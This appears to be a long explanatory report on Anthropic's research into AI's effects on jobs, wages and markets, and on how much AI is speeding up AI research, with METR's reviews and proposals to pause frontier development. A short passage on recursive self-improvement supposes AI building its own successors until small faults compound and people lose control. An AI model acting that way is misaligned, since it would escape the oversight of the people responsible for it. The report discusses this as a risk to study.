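To compare occupations, the team calculates a score called observed exposure, which is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude at work. Time on tasks that Claude assists with, rather than automates, counts at half. If marketing managers spent 30% of their time on tasks that Claude automates and 20% on tasks it assists with, their score would be 0.4. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.22 for cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 0.01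 for all others.

### What the Index and the survey have found since March

On March 24, Anthropic (2026) published the first report after the Institute's launch, which covered one week in February. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land. Automation fell sharply among businesses that build Claude into their own software, but the drop came from a change in how workflows were classified, so it doesn't show that businesses were delegating less.

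By June the team was also studying what people used conversations to produce. Documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations, at 20%. How much people delegated depended heavily on which Anthropic product they used. For a blog post or article, the median conversation in Claude's ordinary chat or its Cowork agent took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

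The June report also included the first results of the monthly survey, from about 9,700 people whose answers the team could link to their use of Claude. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%.

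People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more, although the result held when the company adjusted for how long people had used Claude. Some people who delegate heavily may also be business owners or freelancers, who keep the money they save.

The respondents are very different from the American workforce. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, which employ 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women.

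### Why use of Claude is a poor proxy for job loss

The Index links a conversation to the occupation that usually does the task, which may not be the user's own. For example, when a restaurant owner asks Claude to design a menu, the Index records a designer's task. Managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

In the survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, but anyone who lost work as a result may never appear in the data. The owner who used Claude to make a new menu is a satisfied user, while the designer who would have had the job may not use Claude at all. If the owner would never have hired a designer, nobody lost work, but the conversation with Claude would look the same.

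A job may survive even when Claude fully automates one of its tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* gives the example of a nurse, whose job includes recording vital signs, ordering supplies, drawing blood and bathing patients. If AI took over the first two tasks, the hospital could give the nurse more time with patients or hire fewer nurses, depending on its budget and how many patients it had.

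Claude is also only one of several AI assistants, and a worker can lose a job to any of them. Korinek and colleagues therefore treat observed exposure as a proxy for AI use in general. To find out whether AI is causing people to lose their jobs, researchers have to compare observed exposure with data on employment and pay.

### What employment data and employers show

In July, Peter McCrory, who leads the team's economic work, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, Fortune (2026) reported. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. It had not risen faster among people in jobs with many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs.

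But unemployment figures can miss a fall in hiring. US statistics generally classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or paralegal. For *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), the team conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic itself has been giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to juniors. Companies that already use Claude are not typical employers, but if AI reduces hiring, the change should appear among them early.

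AI may also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, used Index data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was no significant effect for top earners.

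It is too early to blame AI for this. The comparison works only if wages in both groups would have moved together without AI, and pay in many low-wage jobs grew unusually fast after the pandemic and then more slowly.

Slow adoption is probably one reason the team has found so little effect on unemployment. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Those firms employed 32% of workers, but they used AI for only a few of their tasks.

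### Three scenarios for 2030

In September, Korinek and colleagues published a model with three scenarios for how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The model starts from a rough estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could do 14% of work tasks and people used it for 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work tasks.

The upper part of this table shows what the economists assumed for 2030, and the lower part shows the results. "Without AI" means the path the economy would have taken if AI did not exist.

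| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Cognitive wages, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
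| **Other wages, compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Workers' share of income (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment (3.8% without AI)** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A short calculation comes close to the model's result for productivity:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × tasks within reach × share done with AI × gain per task

The formula uses the logarithm of the gain per task, so the extreme scenario's 123% becomes 0.8. The result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14%, and the full model gives 13.4%. GDP rises by much more than this because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital, such as chips and data centers, than it would without AI.

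Wages outside cognitive work rise because tasks are complements in the model. For instance, if AI makes it cheaper to design buildings and get permits for them, developers start more projects and need more construction workers. Cognitive workers can move into those jobs, but not easily, and many are unemployed for a while.

The results for workers depend heavily on two assumptions that are hard to measure. One is how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it is 9.2% lower if adding capital is much harder than the economists assume. The other is how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages can fall freely, they end up 42% lower and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, compared with 24% if wages barely adjust.

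To compare the scenarios with public opinion, the team surveyed 10,980 US adults. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's staff expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of them think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

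In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reports Korinek as saying that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. GDP and unemployment will be less informative in that time because they hardly differ between the scenarios before the end of 2027.

### Could the gains compensate the losers?

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). All of the extra income goes to owners of capital. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), a post on the scenarios, economist Alex Tabarrok stresses that a falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean falling labor income, a general point he had already made in his own research.

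Workers in cognitive occupations earn 31% less in total, while workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

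Compensation could also be much harder. In one case the economists describe, AI automates a lot of work but makes it only moderately more productive, workers struggle to change occupations, and capital is hard to add. GDP is then only 7.2% higher, and making up the cognitive workers' loss would take 84% of that gain. A government would therefore need to know how productive AI is, as well as how many jobs it affects, to tell whether it could afford redistribution.

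### Korinek's argument and the main objection

Korinek argues more broadly, in a paper with Donghyun Suh, that wages depend on a race between automation and investment. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Automation pushes wages down because people whose tasks are taken over by machines have to compete for the remaining human tasks. Wages rise when businesses invest in more machines, because the economy then produces more and needs more of the remaining human work. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse because no human work remains to support them.

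Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Korinek and Philip Trammell argue that if machines could make everything, including more machines, growth would be much faster and workers' share of income would fall. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would have a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

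The main objection is that the parts of the economy AI can't automate will hold back the rest. Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economist, called these parts "weak links" in a September discussion with McCrory, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵颖, 2026). If a new hospital costs $100 million, half for design and administration and half for construction, it would still cost $50 million even if AI made the first half free, and making AI a thousand times better after that wouldn't lower the cost any further.

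Korinek's model already contains a version of this objection, because its tasks complement one another and physical work slows down research. Growth still reaches 15% a year in the extreme scenario. Furman's point is probably more important after 2030, when AI would already have taken over much of the cognitive work and further growth would depend increasingly on physical work.

Other economists doubt that AI will improve enough tasks to raise productivity much. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, according to *GAGI* (2026). McCrory told the Harvard audience that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or almost 20% over a decade. They measure productivity differently, but that can't explain a gap this large.

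McCrory's figure looks too high for current models. He based it on how much time people seem to save in conversations with Claude. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind, in which tasks go about five times as fast with Claude, but they took their own starting point from workplace trials, which found much smaller gains. Acemoglu's figure may be too low, since AI has improved a great deal since he published it in 2024.

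The model also leaves out consumer demand. Fortune (2026) pointed out that if many people lose their jobs, they will spend less, which could lead to more job losses. The government and the Federal Reserve could respond by spending more or cutting interest rates, but the model leaves out policy as well. The drop in spending would matter little in the modest scenario, but it could make the extreme scenario, with 12% unemployment, considerably worse.

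### Could displaced workers change occupations?

In the substantial and extreme scenarios, many programmers and call center agents would have to move into jobs that AI can't easily do, such as nursing or electrical work. Retraining is the most popular policy for helping them. For Anthropic, David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of the Economic Research team reviewed 56 randomized US studies of retraining.

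The training programs produced small gains. An offer of training cost about $13,000 per person and raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Governments recovered more than half of their spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly broke even overall.

Programs that work with employers in a growing industry to train people and place them directly into jobs there did several times better, but attempts to copy them often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. They recommend quickly expanding a leading program for one group of workers and measuring the results.

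In an outside study of a federal program, Jacobs and Canedy analyzed more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many participants went back to their old field, which is often sensible after an ordinary layoff but would be a bad choice if AI were shrinking the whole field.

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), the Economic Research team found that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair are not. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

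This supports the economists' decision to leave robots out of a model that ends in 2030. The 40-year figure is less reliable because AI could make robots cheaper to design and build than past trends suggest. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, Korinek himself listed self-replicating robots that devalue physical labor among the things to expect "soon" in an AI take-off.

### Project Swap: agents that trade for people

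The team has also studied how AI might change markets. One question on the Institute's agenda is when agents that negotiate for people make markets fairer or more efficient. After a pilot called Project Deal, the team ran a more controlled experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), with employees in six offices.

Each employee brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then haggled with the other employees' agents to get its owner a book they would enjoy. To test how well the agents' choices matched their owners' tastes, the team had each employee and their agent rank the same ten books.

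When an agent picked the better of two books, its choice matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent that often misjudges what its owner wants can bargain skillfully for the wrong thing. The team found that the market fell short mostly because agents had too little information about their owners, not because they traded badly.

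The team then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. McCrory said at Harvard that stronger models had systematically got better deals from weaker ones, and that people hadn't noticed the imbalance. Little was at stake in a book swap among colleagues. But if people used agents to negotiate rent or salaries, those who could afford the best model might gain at everyone else's expense, and AI companies could charge more for that advantage.

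## How much is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR made that estimate after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. In June the Institute had published much larger numbers for parts of the work, such as eight times as much code per engineer, but a big gain in one part can add little to the overall pace.

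### The June report

The Institute promised in its May agenda to give more detail about how AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. It did so four weeks later, on June 4, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark combine public benchmarks with internal data.

Favaro and Clark compare Claude's progress to an employee's career. A new engineer gets a precise task, such as repairing a broken button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Favaro and Clark conclude that Claude can now do much of the work at the first two levels but remains well behind people at the third.

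### Why lines of code overstate productivity

In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may slightly understate Claude's share of merged code, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and automatic tools produce some of the code not attributed to Claude.

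To estimate how much more work gets done, Anthropic counted the lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 reached eight times its 2024 level. Favaro and Clark write that this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

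METR's Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research eight times as much code could produce. The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard formula from economics:

gain in research output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. It is much smaller than eight because the formula assumes that researchers think, write and plan experiments no faster than before.

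Even the 2.8 estimate counts every line of code as equally useful, and there are two good reasons not to. The first is that AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers' changes were perhaps 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, although the estimate is rough because there were only ten developers. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the estimated gain in research to around two.

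The other reason is that people use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One example at METR is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa suggests that AI might speed up such work more than twentyfold, but the code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

Longer programs can't explain the whole increase, however. Lines per person were already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. They rose to 5.8 and then eight times the old level in the next two quarters, and Kwa saw little sign that the newer models wrote much longer code. Kwa's best guess was that coding agents let each researcher get about 2.5 times as much done, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

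Anthropic also looked at the quality of Claude's code. Many of its staff thought the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the report, but not all agreed. Claude now also reviews proposed code changes. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai.

### What staff think and what Claude judges

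In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and there is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) ran its own survey on AI use and found that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. It asked separately about the speed and the value of their work, because someone who finishes twice as many tasks has not doubled the value of their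 work if the extra tasks matter less.

A new experiment would be better than a survey, but METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refuse to take part in experiments because they don't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, so an experiment would underestimate the gain. METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier but had only very weak evidence of how much more.

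Anthropic staff's estimates of the speedup have risen over time. An earlier system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model, gave a median of two times and a mean of more than three among heavy users, according to a forum post by wunan. In October 2026, informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, produced an average of about 12 times with Anthropic's best internal model. The surveys had different questions and respondents, and staff answered the Slack polls by clicking on emoji, so the increase from two to 12 is only rough evidence of the trend.

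Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code sessions succeed, which doesn't depend on how productive people feel. A copy of Claude reads the record of each session and decides whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, up from 26% six months earlier.

One of these sessions began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

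The 76% figure has weaknesses, because Claude is grading Claude and people may have learned which problems to give it. But Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which supports the general trend.

Claude does some work that no one would otherwise have done. In April it made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would never have paid someone to spend four years on those errors, so it didn't gain four years of research.

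### Experiments with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude's speed-up on this test rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs hours to reach fourfold.

The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. If Anthropic's engineers had already tuned it well, nobody could have made it 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a speed-up of real training, and considers the comparison with earlier models and with people more informative.

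In a second test, Claude had to design the experiments too. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score ranges from how well the weak model does alone to how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers.

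Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% of questions answered correctly and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people working normal hours for a week. They used about $18,000 of computing power, which was still cheap at $22.50 an hour. Because they worked in parallel, they didn't need months to finish.

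The result has two larger limitations. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. Tasks with a precise score suit AI very well, because an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever scores best, but much of research is working out what to measure.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

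Anthropic tested this kind of judgment more directly with records of its researchers' work from January to March. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

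In moments when the researcher was known to have made a poor choice, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do in ordinary work. If researchers choose badly one time in five, Claude would have the better idea in about 29% of cases (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of cases, which seems unlikely for professional researchers. The calculation is crude because many real decisions fall between these extremes, but it suggests that Claude was still clearly worse than Anthropic's researchers at choosing what to do next. The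 rise from 51% to 64% in five months shows that the gap was narrowing.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up most of a job by a huge factor may speed up the whole job much less. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a project needs 100 hours and Claude does 80 of them 52 times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to about an hour and a half, but the other 20 don't change. The project then takes 21.5 hours, which is about 4.6 times as fast.

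| Share of the work sped up | That share runs 4 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Once AI does its share of the work quickly, making it even faster barely helps. In the middle row, going from 52 times as fast to instant raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 to 5. Keeping AI at 52 times as fast but extending it to another 15% of the work raises the overall speedup to 14.6.

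At Anthropic, Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Will people keep the work that needs judgment?

An obvious objection to the June report is that people may still be doing the work that matters most. If AI can't learn to choose good problems, it will remain a very capable assistant. Researchers disagreed about this before the Institute existed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who think AI's growing use in research will lead to full automation and rapid progress, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

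Favaro and Clark acknowledge that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce research judgment, but they give three replies. The first is Clark's argument from May that AI research is mostly engineering, which Claude does well. The second is that judgment may be just another skill that AI lacks until it suddenly has it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The third is that even if Claude never acquires judgment, people who spend all their time setting directions can steer far more work than before, so progress would still compound.

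The last reply is the weakest. If 5% of the work always needs a person, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times, however good the models get. That would be an enormous gain, but it would level off. For AI to keep accelerating its own development, the human share has to keep shrinking, and that depends on whether AI can learn judgment.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures:

1. **Progress stalls.** Models may hit a limit that only a new idea can overcome, or the world may run short of chips or electricity. Today's models would still change the economy as they spread. The two consider this unlikely, because none of Anthropic's measures has leveled off so far.
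2. **AI does most of the development while people set the direction.** A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, for good purposes or for mass surveillance and manipulation. They think this is where the evidence points.
3. **AI builds its own successors.** The speed of progress would depend on computing power, and people would mostly check the results. AI might solve the problem of keeping its successors safe, or small faults could grow from one generation to the next until people lose control.

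The third is full recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark say it hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but they want developers to be able to slow down together if it gets close.

The report drew some suspicion. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published it while preparing to sell its shares to the public, when investors valued the company at almost $1 trillion. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw in it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Claiming that Claude is speeding up its own development helps Anthropic sell Claude. But Anthropic also published the 20% result and warned readers about its own largest numbers, and it would have done neither if the report were only an advertisement.

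### METR's review of the February risk report

In an earlier risk report, published in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Its argument had a more basic gap, because it covered the danger of AI automating research completely but not the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal before then.

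METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence outsiders can't see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

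Over the following months, Anthropic's public estimates rose gradually. In April it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By late September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

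The August statement was more confident than the version Anthropic kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. "About two" would have been a better summary than "not yet".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

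### METR's November assessment

METR published that review on November 5 together with its much larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). The team saw scores for models Anthropic had not released but did not try those models itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of Claude.

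Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The most important public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. It rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores understate how good its models are.

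Newer, unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

The cause of the speed-up is even harder to determine. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. In late 2025, factors other than AI probably played a large part, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found acceleration across the whole field on three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. People developed that new technique, so acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI is doing the research.

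METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the remaining acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

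Readers have to take much of this on trust, and nobody outside can check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The missing material includes measures of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is believable, since a precise account of what makes its research faster would be valuable to OpenAI or Google.

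METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What a doubling requires

A company that improves its models twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than that, because research also needs computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more in three steps:

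- Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
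- The easiest discoveries come first, so each new one takes more work. After several months of fast progress, the required speed-up may be around ten times.

Ten times is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in the Slack polls, though Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. Kwa used a different formula in July and needed much less:

overall speed-up = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

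With compute held constant, doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Kwa's own estimate that researchers work 2.5 times as fast would give an overall speed-up of about 1.7 times. The two METR researchers disagree by almost a factor of three about what a doubling requires, which shows how little we can learn about the pace of progress from a survey of employees.

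The doubling also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold that Anthropic meets if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The central estimate of the speedup is two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so it is about as likely as not that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

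Lifland and colleagues, forecasters who had studied how AI might automate its own development, responded by moving their forecasts earlier. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

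Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is important if true, because a bottleneck is the best reason to expect the speed-up to level off. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, and METR's main evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Claude's weakness at choosing what to do next would be easy to miss.

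### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its research. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

This is a looser use of the term than Anthropic's. The News International describes the approach as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls far short of AI that builds them alone. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, made this distinction in August, 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon said models could already help design parts of other models, much as people once used steam engines to build better steam engines, but the technology was still far from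 full recursive self-improvement.

Sekhon nonetheless expected it within the next few years and called it the core investment case for the industry's capital spending. That gives AI companies a reason to tell investors it is coming. The two executives' remarks can't be compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because neither executive said how much faster Google's models are improving.

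## What has the Institute contributed to proposals to slow AI development?

In June, the Institute argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier AI development, and in September it published three measures that could help outsiders monitor a slowdown. The plan for slowing down came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic has begun the plan's first step by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but AI developers do not appear to have agreed on any common limit.

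### The option to pause

In Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement, Favaro and Clark argued for making it possible to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and safety research could catch up. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Fortune overstated this by describing it as a call for an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark wanted the ability to pause, and they stated an expectation about Anthropic that depended on its competitors.

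A single lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was ahead. In an NPR interview in September, Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem". If two labs would both prefer a slower race but only one slows down, the other takes its customers and its lead. Each lab therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, unless they have an agreement and can check that both are keeping it.

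A meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and the hard part is checking that they have. Favaro and Clark doubt that the labs could reliably tell whether any of them was cheating. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that have many ordinary purposes. Labs would also have a very strong incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to say what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

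Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years.

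AI development is also harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can recognize and count missiles, but a data center looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Favaro and Clark add that the equipment and trust needed for arms control took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei made a more definite proposal on September 12, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He calls this pacing. It means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm that it is, rather than halting training.

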